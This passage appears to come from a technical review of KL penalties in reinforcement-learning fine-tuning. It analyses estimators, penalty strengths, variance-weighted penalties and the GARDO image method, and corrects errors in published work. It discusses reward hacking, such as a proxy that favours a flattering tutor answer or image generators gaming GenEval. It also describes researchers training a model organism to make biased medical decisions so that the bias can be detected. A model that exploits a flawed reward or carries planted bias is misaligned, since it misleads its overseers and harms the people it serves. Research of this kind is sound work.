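The estimate $k_3$ is zero when the two models agree on a token's probability and positive otherwise, and its average over the trained model's own samples is the KL divergence. But training follows the gradient of $k_3$, which differs from the gradient of the divergence. For a sampled token, the $k_3$ update raises the log-probability with weight $u-1$, where $u$ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the trained model's. The correct weight is $\log u$. If the reference model gives a token probability 0.1 and the trained model gives it 0.0001, then $u=1000$ and the two weights are 999 and 6.9.

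*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on a later DeepSeek-AI model, attributes noisy updates and unstable training to these very large weights. Its developers multiply the estimate by $\pi/\pi_{\text{old}}$, where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the slightly older version of the model that generated the response. Differentiating this product gives the weight $\log u$, scaled by the same ratio. The Skywork comparison used the K3 estimator, so some of the harm may come from the estimator rather than from restraint itself.

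Dropping the penalty also saves memory and time, because developers no longer have to keep the reference model in memory or run it on every response. Zhang and colleagues count this among the advantages of GPG, a simplified training method. They also report that a KL penalty can significantly limit how much responses lengthen during training, and that longer responses often accompany better reasoning. If longer reasoning yields more correct answers, a penalty that prevents it causes a forgone gain. The saved memory and time don't count as forgone gain, even if the developer uses them for more training and gets a better model.

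### What the penalty prevents when the reward is accurate

Some runs did worse without a penalty even though a program could check the answers. *APO* (2025) trained a model that handles both images and text. Without the penalty, the model scored higher for most of training on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images. Later its score began to fall, while the penalised model kept improving. The penalised model was also consistently better on general benchmarks. The researchers attribute the decline to forgetting. The penalty therefore held back gains on MathVista early in training but limited the alignment tax throughout, so a developer's view of it would depend on when the run stopped.

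Lu and colleagues tested a much stronger penalty by raising $\beta$ from 0.001 to 0.04 in plain GRPO and extending the run. This delayed the collapse in accuracy that often ends long training runs, but accuracy was substantially lower. They attribute this to reduced exploration, since the penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. They show the gap only as a curve, so its exact size is unclear. At $\beta=0.04$, the optimum still multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion, which would make it almost perfectly accurate. The lost accuracy therefore arose during training, as in the Skywork run.

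Their own method gets some of the same stability without a penalty. It varies the instructions that accompany each problem and rewards the model for following the requested format. On the three models in the table it reached averages of 45.2, 58.2 and 56.2, all higher than GRPO's and DAPO's. Training continued to improve for more than 2,000 steps, whereas Dr. GRPO and DAPO collapsed after roughly 400 to 1,500. The method only postpones collapse, but these results suggest that developers don't always have to choose between stability and accuracy.

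In another case, the penalty prevented a training failure caused by a software mismatch. Developers often generate responses with one program and compute updates with another, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes a test on the model Ling-2.5-flash-Base in which this gap kept growing without a KL penalty until the reward crashed. With the penalty, training stayed stable. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a more targeted remedy for the mismatch, which is to ignore a below-average response if the current model has become much less likely to give it than the version that generated it.

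All of these failures can occur even when the reward is accurate. If a developer set the penalty to zero wherever the proxy was accurate, the model could still lose general ability or the training run could collapse. The best penalty for an accurate reward may therefore be small but not zero, unless other methods prevent these failures.

### Learned rewards and early stopping

There is more hacking for a penalty to prevent when the proxy is a reward model. Gao and colleagues tested how well a penalty prevents it by training a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against a proxy reward model of the same size, using several penalty strengths. The gold score at a given KL divergence was the same for every strength. A stronger penalty only made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping training at that point would have.

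At a given divergence, the penalised runs reached a higher proxy score but not a measurably higher gold score, so the penalty widened the gap between the two. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. Their algorithm also limits how far each update can move the model from a recent version of itself, so even the run with $\beta=0$ was somewhat restrained.

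They also fitted a curve to the gold score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, and two constants $a$ and $b$, the gain from reinforcement learning is approximately

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at $d^\star=e^{a/b-1}$, where the gain is $b\,d^\star$. At any other distance, the share of the peak gain that remains is

$$\frac{R(d)}{R(d^\star)}=x\,(1-\log x),\qquad x=\frac{d}{d^\star}.$$

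If a strong penalty stops the model at half the best distance, it keeps 85% of the possible gain, compared with only 61% if it goes twice the best distance. On this curve, stopping short by a given factor loses less than overshooting by the same factor, so a cautious developer has reason to give up some gain.

The curve also roughly shows what happens when two domains share one penalty. Gao and colleagues could use the same $a$ for reward models of every size. Larger reward models gave better gold scores, so their $b$ must be smaller and their best distance greater. Suppose that each domain follows its own curve with $a=1$, that the penalty stops both at the same distance, and that $b$ is 0.5 for the less accurate reward.

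| $b$ for the more accurate reward | Best separate distances | Best shared distance | Total gain lost by sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.7 and 4.5 | 3.4 | 3% |
| 0.3 | 2.7 and 10.3 | 4.5 | 19% |

These values of $a$ and $b$ are illustrative, and nobody has checked that two domains in one run behave like two separate runs. Still, the loss is small when the rewards are similarly accurate and grows quickly as the gap in accuracy widens. A developer with two moderately good reward models may have little reason to set separate penalties.

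To do better than early stopping, a penalty has to give the model more true reward at the same KL divergence. A comparison with best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the developer draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, suggests that this is possible. The best of 1,000 responses has a KL divergence of only about 5.9, and Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more divergence for the same improvement. They point out that a model can change in ways that affect neither the proxy reward nor the true reward. A KL penalty applies to those changes too.

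Later work suggests that the early-stopping result is less general than it first seemed. Retraining the reward model and resetting the reference both gave more true reward than changing $\beta$ alone. A penalty can also be essential when nobody stops the run in time. In the language-model experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, only the unpenalised run ended below the base model.

### Rewards based on the model's own confidence

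A much worse proxy rewards a model for being confident. It needs no answer key, but it helps only as long as confident answers tend to be correct. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, tested four such rewards on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with 6,753 programming problems. Self-certainty rewards next-token predictions that are far from uniform, and token entropy rewards predictions with little uncertainty. Trajectory entropy rewards responses to which the model assigns high probability, and probability disparity rewards a large gap in probability between the two most likely tokens.

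These proxies worked poorly on this model. When Jin and colleagues allowed responses of up to 16,000 tokens, the model scored 18.5% on LiveCodeBench v5, a set of programming problems, after training on actual test cases, 15.2% after training on random rewards, and 14.5% after training on the best confidence reward. Training made the model more confident in both right and wrong programs, so its confidence became a worse guide to correctness.

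The penalty comparison used responses of up to 8,192 tokens. The table shows each run's highest and final accuracy on LiveCodeBench v5, in percent.

| Reward | Peak, $\beta=0$ | End, $\beta=0$ | Peak, $\beta=0.005$ | End, $\beta=0.005$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 15.2 | 9.3 | 15.0 | 13.0 |
| Token entropy | 16.6 | 13.9 | 16.0 | 12.7 |
| Trajectory entropy | 15.1 | 13.9 | 15.3 | 14.2 |
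| Probability disparity | 15.0 | 13.3 | 15.9 | 14.1 |

Every run ended below its peak accuracy, with or without the penalty. The penalty slowed the growth of confidence, and final accuracy was higher with it for three of the four rewards. The largest difference, 3.7 points for self-certainty, is misleading because the penalised run ended at step 80 and the other at step 200. A fairer comparison is with an unpenalised self-certainty run that sampled 8 responses to each problem instead of 16. At step 80, that run scored 14.6% and the penalised run scored 13.0%, so sampling fewer responses preserved more accuracy than the penalty did.

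The other differences are small. Jin and colleagues are also inconsistent about how the unpenalised runs failed. In their main results, they report that all four confidence rewards shortened responses to under 1,100 tokens by step 100, but in their detailed comparisons, they report that three of them lengthened responses to about 8,000 tokens. In another test on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a programming model, the penalty again slowed the collapse without substantially improving final accuracy.

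This fits the theory that a penalty can restrain a confidently wrong proxy but not correct it. The formula for the optimum doesn't strictly apply, however, because it assumes a fixed reward. Here the reward grows as the model becomes more confident, so the proxy changes during training.

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) describes training with the self-certainty reward across a range of penalty strengths. Stability traded off against performance, and moderate strengths gave the best accuracy, as in the tutor example.

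Jin and colleagues' results show how much a proxy's accuracy can depend on the model being trained. On Qwen3-4B, training on self-certainty reached 41.5% on LiveCodeBench v5, compared with 34.6% for training on test cases. If the argument about forgone gain is right, the same penalty should have prevented more improvement on this model than on the ones where self-certainty failed. But Jin and colleagues compared penalties only on the other two models, and only with the confidence rewards. Repeating the comparisons on Qwen3-4B and with the test-case reward would have shown directly whether the best penalty strength depends on the proxy's accuracy.

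### A KL penalty in supervised fine-tuning

How well a penalty preserves a model's existing abilities tells us more about the alignment tax than about forgone gain. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, tested this in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to reproduce given answers. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to make biased medical decisions based on a patient's age, race or gender, so that other researchers could practise detecting the bias. Ideally, the model would learn the bias and keep the rest of its medical knowledge.

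They had noticed that direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, preserved more knowledge than supervised fine-tuning. DPO by design tends to keep the model near the reference model, so they added an explicit KL penalty with $\beta=0.1$ to supervised fine-tuning to test whether this explained the difference. The table shows accuracy on general medical questions as a share of the original model's accuracy, averaged over the runs that learned the bias.

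| Trained bias | Supervised | Supervised with KL penalty | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.732 | 0.747 | 0.850 |
| Race | 0.908 | 0.911 | 1.000 |
| Gender | 0.841 | 0.832 | 0.958 |

The penalty changed accuracy by at most 0.015, well within the noise. But the test could have missed a moderate benefit, because only one to three supervised runs in each group learned the bias, and most of the averages are uncertain by more than 0.1. Three runs learned the age bias with the penalty, compared with one without it, and the counts for the race bias were the same.

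The way the researchers applied the penalty may explain the result. They trained the model to answer each question with only its choice, and the penalty compared the two models only on those responses. The loss appeared on other medical questions, where the penalty did not directly limit changes in the model's answers. A penalty on behaviour can protect an ability only to the extent that the training prompts exercise it.

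Moving the weights back toward the original model after training worked better. In one DPO-trained model with the age bias, Wang and colleagues could undo 20% of the change in the weights without making the biased decisions noticeably rarer. As they undid more, medical accuracy recovered from 82% to 97% of its original level, but the bias became too weak once they had undone 40% of the change. This is a uniform restraint because it shrinks every change by the same proportion. It didn't noticeably weaken the bias at first because training had moved the model further than the target behaviour needed.

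### Different strengths for different domains

The closest large-scale example for the argument against a uniform penalty is in *DeepSeek-V3.2*. DeepSeek-AI first trained specialist models in six domains, including mathematics, programming and web search, and used their outputs to train a general model. A final stage of reinforcement learning then mixed reasoning tasks, tasks that use software tools, and training on human preferences. DeepSeek-AI scored the outcomes of reasoning and tool-use tasks with rules, and scored general tasks with a reward model that used a separate rubric for each prompt. The final stage therefore combined rewards that probably differ in accuracy.

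The developers write that "different domains benefit from varying strengths of KL regularization" and that in some domains, such as mathematics, a relatively weak penalty or none can improve performance. They give no values of $\beta$ or scores with this statement, and they don't say whether they varied the penalty in the specialist runs, the final stage or both.

The observation fits the argument, because mathematics has some of the most reliable rewards. But DeepSeek-AI doesn't attribute the difference to reliability, and mathematics also involves longer reasoning and probably puts different demands on exploration. If reliability is the main reason, programming should also do well with a weak penalty, and general tasks judged by rubrics should need a stronger one, but the report names only mathematics.

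Setting the penalty by domain would also leave it uniform within each domain. The reward for reasoning and tool-use tasks includes a length penalty and a bonus for keeping to one language. A lower $\beta$ for mathematics gives the model more freedom to find correct answers, but also more freedom to exploit those two terms.

A direct test would train three versions of one model on both program-checked and learned rewards. The first would use the best single $\beta$, the second would use a weaker penalty for the checked tasks and a stronger one for the rest, and the third would swap those two strengths. If the second scored highest on an independent measure of true reward, at the same overall divergence, the reward's reliability would be a much more convincing explanation for its advantage than extra tuning or faster training. Some experiments in image generation come closer to this design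 by comparing a uniform penalty with one applied only where the reward is doubtful.

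## Strengthening the penalty only where the reward is doubtful

A developer who can estimate how reliable the reward is for each response can raise the penalty for responses whose reward is doubtful and lower it for the rest. One proposal does this for language models by weighting the penalty by the variance of the reward. Another, for image generators, applies the penalty only to the roughly one-tenth of generated images whose rewards are most doubtful. Both were tested in training runs, so readers can check whether the weighting recovered any of the gain lost under a uniform penalty or only made training safer.

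### An ellipsoid instead of a ball

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan describe the variance-weighted penalty in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*. The estimated reward $\hat R(x,y)$ is again the true reward plus independent Gaussian noise, whose variance $\sigma^2(x,y)$ can differ between responses. Because the noise has mean zero, this assumption rules out consistent errors, such as the proxy always overrating the tutor's praise.

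Let $\delta(y)$ again be the change in the probability of response $y$. An ordinary quadratic limit keeps $\sum_y\delta(y)^2$ below some number $\varepsilon$, so the permitted changes form a ball around the reference model. The weighted limit is

$$\sum_y\sigma^2(y)\,\delta(y)^2\le\tilde\varepsilon .$$

The permitted changes now form an ellipsoid, long in the directions of well-measured responses and short in the directions of noisy ones. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan set $\tilde\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$ times the smallest variance, so the ellipsoid just fits inside the ball. A response with 25 times the smallest variance can then move a fifth as far as the least noisy one.

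Suppose a model initially gives three responses with equal probability, and the worst one gets the highest estimate. The last two columns show the best move within the ball and within the ellipsoid, in percentage points.

| Response | True reward | Estimate | Variance | Shift, ball | Shift, ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 3.0 | 25 | +8.3 | +1.0 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1 | −7.7 | −7.7 |
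| C | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1 | −0.7 | +6.7 |

Both moves take probability away from B. The ball moves nearly all of it to A, and the average true reward falls by 0.045, while the ellipsoid moves most of it to C, and the average true reward rises by 0.028. The weighted method did much better in the paper's own three-response simulation for the same reason.

The paper's main theorem is that the weighted move is never more likely than the uniform one to leave the model worse than the reference. The published proof omits the requirement that the changes in probability add up to zero, so it allows every response to become more likely at once. Restoring the requirement means measuring each reward relative to an average, as in the table. The theorem still holds with this change, as long as no probability reaches zero.

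The theorem concerns only the direction of the move, because the length of a small step doesn't affect whether it raises or lowers the true reward. The sizes of the two regions therefore cancel out of the proof, but they do determine how much the model gains. In the earlier example with two equal slopes and error variances of 1 and 100, a uniform move of length 1 has an expected gain of 1.41 with a standard deviation of 7.1. The best move in the ellipsoid that fits inside the ball has an expected gain of 1.00 with a standard deviation of 1.0. To recover the forgone gain, the developer would have to enlarge the ellipsoid until it extends beyond the ball in the reliable direction. At the same standard deviation of 7.1, the expected gain would then be 7.1, as the risk-budget calculation implies, provided that the slope stays constant over a much longer move. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan chose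 the smaller region, so their theorem is only about safety.

### The optimum of a weighted KL penalty

For training, the researchers replace the squared changes with a weighted KL penalty, which fits into existing programs. Each sampled response earns

$$\hat R(x,y)-\sigma^2(x,y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} .$$

A response that is twice as likely as under the reference model loses 0.35 points if its variance is 0.5 and 5.5 points if its variance is 8.

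The paper gives the best model under this kind of penalty as $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp\!\big(\hat R/(\beta\sigma^2)\big)$, rescaled to sum to one. This is the usual formula with $\beta\sigma^2$ in place of $\beta$, and it is wrong unless all the variances are equal. The proof divides each response's reward and penalty by that response's own $\beta\sigma^2$. This changes the problem when the variances differ, because the optimum is only guaranteed to stay the same if every term is divided by the same number.

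To find the actual optimum, write $R$ for the estimated reward and $w(y)$ for the weight, and maximise

$$\sum_y\pi(y)R(y)-\beta\sum_y w(y)\,\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

while keeping the probabilities' sum at one. A constraint of this kind brings in a multiplier $\mu$, and setting the derivative for each response to $\mu$ gives

$$\pi(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)-\mu}{\beta\,w(y)}-1\right).$$

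When every weight is the same, the part with $\mu$ is a constant factor that cancels in the rescaling. Otherwise, $\mu/(\beta w(y))$ varies between responses and has to stay in the formula.

Adding the same constant to every reward reveals the error. This can't change which model is best, because every model's average reward rises by the same amount. In the correct formula, $\mu$ rises by the constant and nothing else changes. But the published formula divides the constant by a different number for each response, so its answer depends on where the reward scale's zero is set.

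The weighted penalty also isn't smallest at the reference model. Suppose two responses have equal rewards, reference probabilities of 50% each, and weights of 4 and 1. The rewards give no reason to move, yet the optimum gives the responses probabilities of about 26% and 74%. The penalty there is $-0.39\beta$, compared with zero at the reference, so it acts as a bonus for moving. This happens because the logarithm is negative for a response that has become less likely, and a large weight multiplies that negative number.

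Adding two terms to the penalty removes the bonus:

$$\sum_y w(y)\left[\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-\pi(y)+\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\right].$$

Each bracket is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise, so the reference model has the lowest penalty whatever the weights. With equal weights the extra terms cancel, which leaves the ordinary KL penalty. The optimum becomes

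$$\pi(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)-\mu}{\beta\,w(y)}\right).$$

Here $\mu$ is a break-even reward. Responses that score above it become more likely and those that score below it become less likely, but the probability of a heavily weighted response changes little either way. In the example with two equal rewards, $\mu$ equals that shared reward, so both responses stay at 50%.

The original penalty equals this repaired one plus $\sum_y w(y)\big(\pi(y)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$. Using the original penalty is therefore equivalent to applying the repaired one and also subtracting $\beta w(y)$ from the reward of every response. Subtracting from the reward in this way is a separate form of caution with its own literature.

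The arithmetic tutor's three answers show how much these differences matter. As before, the proxy scores are 0 for the ordinary answer, 1 for the clear answer, and 1 for the flattering answer, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Suppose the developer gives the flattering answer a weight of 10 and the other two a weight of 1.

| Method | Ordinary | Clear | Flattering | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform KL penalty | 0.55 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0 |
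| Repaired weighted penalty | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Original weighted penalty | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| Published formula | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Published formula, all scores lowered by 5 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.997 | −1.00 |

Every weighted version beats the uniform penalty here because the developer has correctly put the large weight on the doubtful answer. The original penalty does slightly better than the repaired one only because that answer, flattery, is bad. The original pushes flattery below its starting probability, which would have been a mistake if flattery had been good. The last row shows the published formula's result with the reward model's zero in a different place, and reward models have no natural zero.

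These problems may not have affected the runs. *Towards Reliable Alignment* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024) describes an earlier version of the method, which subtracts the weighted term from each sampled reward and then runs proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard training algorithm. This kind of update makes a response more likely if its reward after the subtraction is above average and less likely if it is below. The policy stops changing when $R-\beta w\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the same for every response, which is exactly the condition for the repaired optimum. Training therefore moves the policy toward the repaired optimum if each response counts as a single choice, although neither paper derives this result.

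GRPO already uses the K3 estimator, which *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) notes is never negative. Developers can therefore get the repaired penalty exactly by multiplying $k_3$ by $w$ and averaging over the trained model's responses, although the penalty's gradient still needs DeepSeek-AI's correction.

The bound that Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan use to motivate their method contains another slip. It states that, with high probability, the estimated gain minus $\beta$ times its standard deviation is no larger than the best achievable true gain. For $N$ possible prompt-response pairs, they put the chance of failure at no more than $\exp(-N/\beta^2)$, which would make a weaker penalty safer. The proof's steps give $\exp(-\beta^2/N)$ instead. For this probability to be small, $\beta$ must be well above $\sqrt{N}$, which is astronomically large for text, so the bound doesn't help in choosing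 $\beta$.

### Eighty models per method

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan tested the weighted penalty on GPT-2, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Mistral-7B. For each combination of language model and reward source, they trained 80 models with an ordinary KL penalty and 80 with the weighted one. They defined risk as the share of trained models that scored below the reference model on the true reward.

For GPT-2, the reward was the average score from ten heads, which are small final layers attached to one shared network, and the weight was the variance of their scores. A larger reward model with 8 billion parameters provided the true reward. For the other two language models, the researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash or DeepSeek-V3 to imagine a diverse population and estimate, as a range between 1 and 100, how pleasing people would find a text. They drew the training reward at random from this range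 and used its midpoint as the true reward.

| Model | Reward source | Risk, uniform | Risk, weighted | Mean reward, uniform | Mean reward, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Ensemble | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.48 | 0.41 | 29.21 | 29.25 |
| Mistral-7B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.36 | 0.07 | 33.09 | 33.06 |
| Mistral-7B | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 45.97 | 45.98 |
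| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.29 | 0.24 | 28.37 | 28.36 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.39 | 0.16 | 32.12 | 32.13 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 46.01 | 46.00 |

Risk fell in every row, and no difference in mean reward was statistically significant. The paper calls all seven reductions in risk significant, but with 80 models per group, only four are significant under a standard one-sided test. The reductions of five and seven points have p-values of about 0.2.

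For GPT-2, the risk is lower because the variance of the true reward across the 80 models fell from 0.076 to 0.012. If the results are normally distributed with these means and variances, both risks are consistent with a reference model that scores about 0.16. That would mean uniform training gained about 0.15 on average and weighted training about 0.18. The method therefore made a bad outcome much less likely without clearly raising the average. It may still have recovered a moderate amount of the forgone gain, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference in means runs from about −0.04 to 0.10.

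The other six rows provide little evidence about forgone gain, because the same bell-curve calculation implies that uniform training raised the mean by at most about a quarter of a point on the 100-point scale. The learning rate for Qwen was roughly 4,500 times smaller than for GPT-2. The reward in these rows is also right on average by construction, so they test protection against noise, not against a reward that is confidently wrong.

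To compare the methods fairly on GPT-2, the researchers set $\beta$ to 0.2 for the uniform penalty and 0.05 for the weighted one, so that both groups ended at a similar KL divergence. The ten scoring heads typically disagreed with a variance of about 4 on benchmark responses, so the typical penalty was about the same in both groups. Matching the measured divergence is still the better check. *MGE-PO* (2026), which weights the $k_3$ penalty on each token by the model's uncertainty about the next word, warns that the average weight doesn't determine the overall strength, because the weights can be correlated with the divergence.

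The earlier version of the experiment had a less favourable result. Banerjee and Gopalan weighted the penalty by the standard deviation instead of the variance, trained 40 GPT-2 models per method on openings of film reviews, and again matched the divergence. The mean reward was 0.19 for the reference model, 0.34 with the uniform penalty and 0.22 with the weighted one. Weighting therefore lost about 80% of the improvement, and the gap between the two penalties' means was nearly three standard errors. The weighted models' rewards again varied less, with a variance of 0.012 against 0.06. But their average was barely above the reference's, so if the rewards are normally distributed, about 39% of the weighted models scored below the reference average, compared with 27% of the uniform ones.

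In theory, weighting should help more when the variances are more uneven. The 2025 paper tested this by narrowing the reward range for Qwen in steps from 1–100 to 1–10. The ratio of the uniform method's variance to the weighted method's fell as predicted, from 4.5 to 1.8. However, the paper's measure of unevenness fell by a factor of about 155, and shrinking every range to a tenth would by itself cut it by a factor of 100. Most of that drop therefore came from the smaller scale of the rewards. Rescaling also changes the weighted penalty relative to the reward, because variances shrink faster than scores. A better test would keep the average variance fixed and change only how it is spread across responses.

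### GARDO and the most doubtful images

The reward in image generation often measures one attribute accurately and leaves out the rest. GenEval, a common benchmark, uses an object detector to check whether an image contains the requested objects in the right numbers, colours and positions, but it doesn't measure whether the image looks good. An image generator trained on GenEval alone learns to produce the right objects against blurred, noisy backgrounds.

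*GARDO* (He, Ye et al., 2025) argues that only images with spurious rewards need a penalty. Its method generates 24 images for each prompt and applies the KL penalty to those with the most doubtful scores, about two in 24. The other images contribute to training without a penalty.

To find the doubtful images, GARDO compares the proxy with two other reward models: Aesthetic, which scores visual appeal, and ImageReward, which predicts human preferences. Let $W(x)$ be the share of the other images in the batch that image $x$ beats on the proxy, and let $W_1(x)$ and $W_2(x)$ be the same shares for the other two models. The disagreement score is

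$$U(x)=W(x)-\tfrac12\big(W_1(x)+W_2(x)\big).$$

An image that beats 95% of the batch on the proxy but only 20% and 30% on the other two models has a score of 0.70. Because the formula uses ranks, the three models don't need a common scale. An image that the proxy underrates gets a negative score, so it is unlikely to incur a penalty.

Unlike the models in an ordinary ensemble, Aesthetic and ImageReward measure things that GenEval does not, so their disagreement with GenEval can reveal a flat direction. This information comes from outside the proxy, as the result of Moya and colleagues requires.

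The penalised share is 10% at the start of training. It grows by a tenth when the average disagreement rises above its highest value in the last 20 rounds, and shrinks by a tenth when the disagreement drops below its lowest value in that period. In practice the share stayed near 10%.

GARDO also resets the reference model after at most 100 updates, or sooner if the KL term passes a small threshold. Without resets, the penalty grows as the model improves and eventually limits progress. A third component rewards variety. When an image scores above average for its prompt, GARDO multiplies its advantage (its score minus the average) by its distance from the most similar image in the group.

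Applying the KL penalty only to selected images doesn't cause the problem where two options with equal rewards move to 26% and 74%. GARDO builds on *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a method for training models that turn random noise into an image in small steps. In that method, the KL term at each step is a multiple of the squared distance between the predictions of the trained model and the reference. The term is never negative for any image, so applying it to only some images can't create a bonus for moving away from the reference.

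The penalty doesn't lower a doubtful image's reward, though. If the image scores well on the proxy, training still makes it more likely, while the penalty pulls the model's predictions for that image back toward the reference.

### GARDO's results

He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval for 2,000 steps. They evaluated the results with several scores not used in training, including HPSv3 and PickScore, two reward models that predict which images people prefer. Diversity is the average difference between images made for the same prompt.

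| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | PickScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 21.92 | 15.60 |
| Uniform penalty, $\beta=0.01$ | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the variety component, $\beta=0.04$ | 0.95 | 8.61 | 22.10 | 19.98 |
| GARDO, $\beta=0.04$ | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 24.95 |

GARDO reached the same GenEval score as training without a penalty and avoided most of the fall in HPSv3, so it is clearly better than no penalty. Its advantage over the uniform penalty is less clear, because it scored 0.14 higher on GenEval but 0.90 lower on HPSv3. The uniform penalty raised HPSv3 above the base model's score, while GARDO ended slightly below that score. The better choice between the two depends on how much image quality a developer would give up for more accurate objects.

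The pattern was similar when the reward was the accuracy of text in the image. After 600 steps, text accuracy was 0.93 without a penalty, 0.86 with the uniform penalty and 0.92 with GARDO. The HPSv3 scores, in the same order, were 8.11, 9.89 and 9.75.

He et al. also count Aesthetic and ImageReward among the unseen measures. GARDO never trains toward them directly, but it uses both to decide which images to penalise, so an improvement on either is weaker evidence than one on HPSv3 or PickScore. In a separate run, they replaced the reward with a mixture of 80% text accuracy and 10% each of Aesthetic and ImageReward. Text accuracy then improved much more slowly, so the two models were more useful for deciding which images to penalise than as part of the reward.

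GARDO's strongest result is in the paper's appendix, where He and colleagues apply it to DiffusionNFT, another training algorithm, with $\beta=0.04$ for both kinds of penalty. After 400 steps, the uniform penalty reached 0.72 on GenEval and 11.51 on HPSv3, while GARDO reached 0.95 and 12.17, so there was no trade-off here between the reward and HPSv3. After 1,200 steps, the uniform run reached 0.90 on GenEval, but its HPSv3 score fell to 10.04. Every trained model lost much of the base model's diversity, including GARDO, whose diversity score was 14.57.

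### A lower ceiling or slower training

The gap between 0.81 and 0.95 on GenEval may mostly reflect slower training rather than a permanent loss. Liu and colleagues trained the same base model on GenEval with a uniform penalty of $\beta=0.04$, four times as strong as in the GARDO comparison, and still reached 0.95, though this took longer than training without the penalty. On DeQA, a measure of image quality, the base model scored 4.07, the penalised model 4.01 and the unpenalised model 2.77. On the text task, accuracy was nearly the same with the penalty (0.92) as without it (0.93).

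Liu and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty is not equivalent to early stopping, though Gao and colleagues found the opposite for language models. The penalised run eventually matched the unpenalised run's GenEval score while preserving image quality, whereas stopping early would have left the score lower.

*dFlowGRPO* (2026) trained a different type of image generator on GenEval, once without a penalty and once with a uniform penalty of $\beta=0.01$. The two runs improved at a similar pace and both reached 0.93 after 3,300 steps, and the penalised model scored significantly better on most other measures. The shortfall that He and colleagues found at the same $\beta$ is therefore not a general property of uniform penalties in image generation. Speed still matters when each step is expensive, because a developer who can run only 2,000 steps would lose the 0.14 whether or not longer training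 could recover it.

### Which part of GARDO helps

GARDO changes several things at once, and the paper tests only some of them separately. Dropping the variety component lowers HPSv3 from 9.27 to 8.61, so this component accounts for part of the protection. No run separates the gate that selects doubtful images from the resets.

The resets could explain much of the faster training. A run of 2,000 steps includes at least 20 resets. In theory, 20 resets at $\beta=0.04$ lead to the same optimum as a single round at $\beta=0.002$, if each round reaches its own optimum. Resets also helped language models when no estimate of reliability was used.

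The penalty strengths in the main comparison also differ. GARDO applies $\beta=0.04$ to about a tenth of the images, an average of 0.004 across all images, which is less than half the uniform run's 0.01. *MGE-PO* warns that the average is only a rough guide to the total restraint, but a uniform run at 0.004 would have been a natural comparison. It might have trained faster than the run at 0.01 and kept more image quality than the run without a penalty.

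A counting test gives some further evidence. He and colleagues trained models to draw one to nine objects, then asked them for ten or eleven. The table shows how often the models drew the right number.

| Training | 1–9 objects | 10 objects | 11 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Uniform penalty, $\beta=0.04$ | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Uniform penalty, $\beta=0.01$ | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
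| No penalty | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| GARDO | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

A detector can check counts fairly reliably, so the lower scores under a uniform penalty directly measure how much improvement the penalty prevented within the training budget. On the trained range, the penalty lowered the score by 0.36 at $\beta=0.04$ and by 0.21 at $\beta=0.01$. On the new counts, the lighter penalty barely lowered the score.

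GARDO scores 0.38 for ten objects, higher than the run without any penalty. The variety component is a more likely cause than the relaxed penalty on reliable images, which can't explain a gain over a run that had no penalty to relax. In a toy problem with several separate clusters of high reward, the variety component alone let the model find them all, including one that the starting model rarely produced.

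Two more runs with the same resets, variety component and $\beta$ would test the gate itself. One would penalise the tenth of images with the highest disagreement scores, and the other a random tenth. If both runs gave the same GenEval and HPSv3 scores, GARDO's advantage would come from a lighter penalty and a moving reference rather than from penalising the images whose reward is doubtful.

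## Discounting a doubtful reward instead of raising the penalty

A developer who doubts a response's score can also lower the score and leave the penalty unchanged. A stronger penalty keeps the response's probability near its reference value, while a lower score can push the probability below that value.

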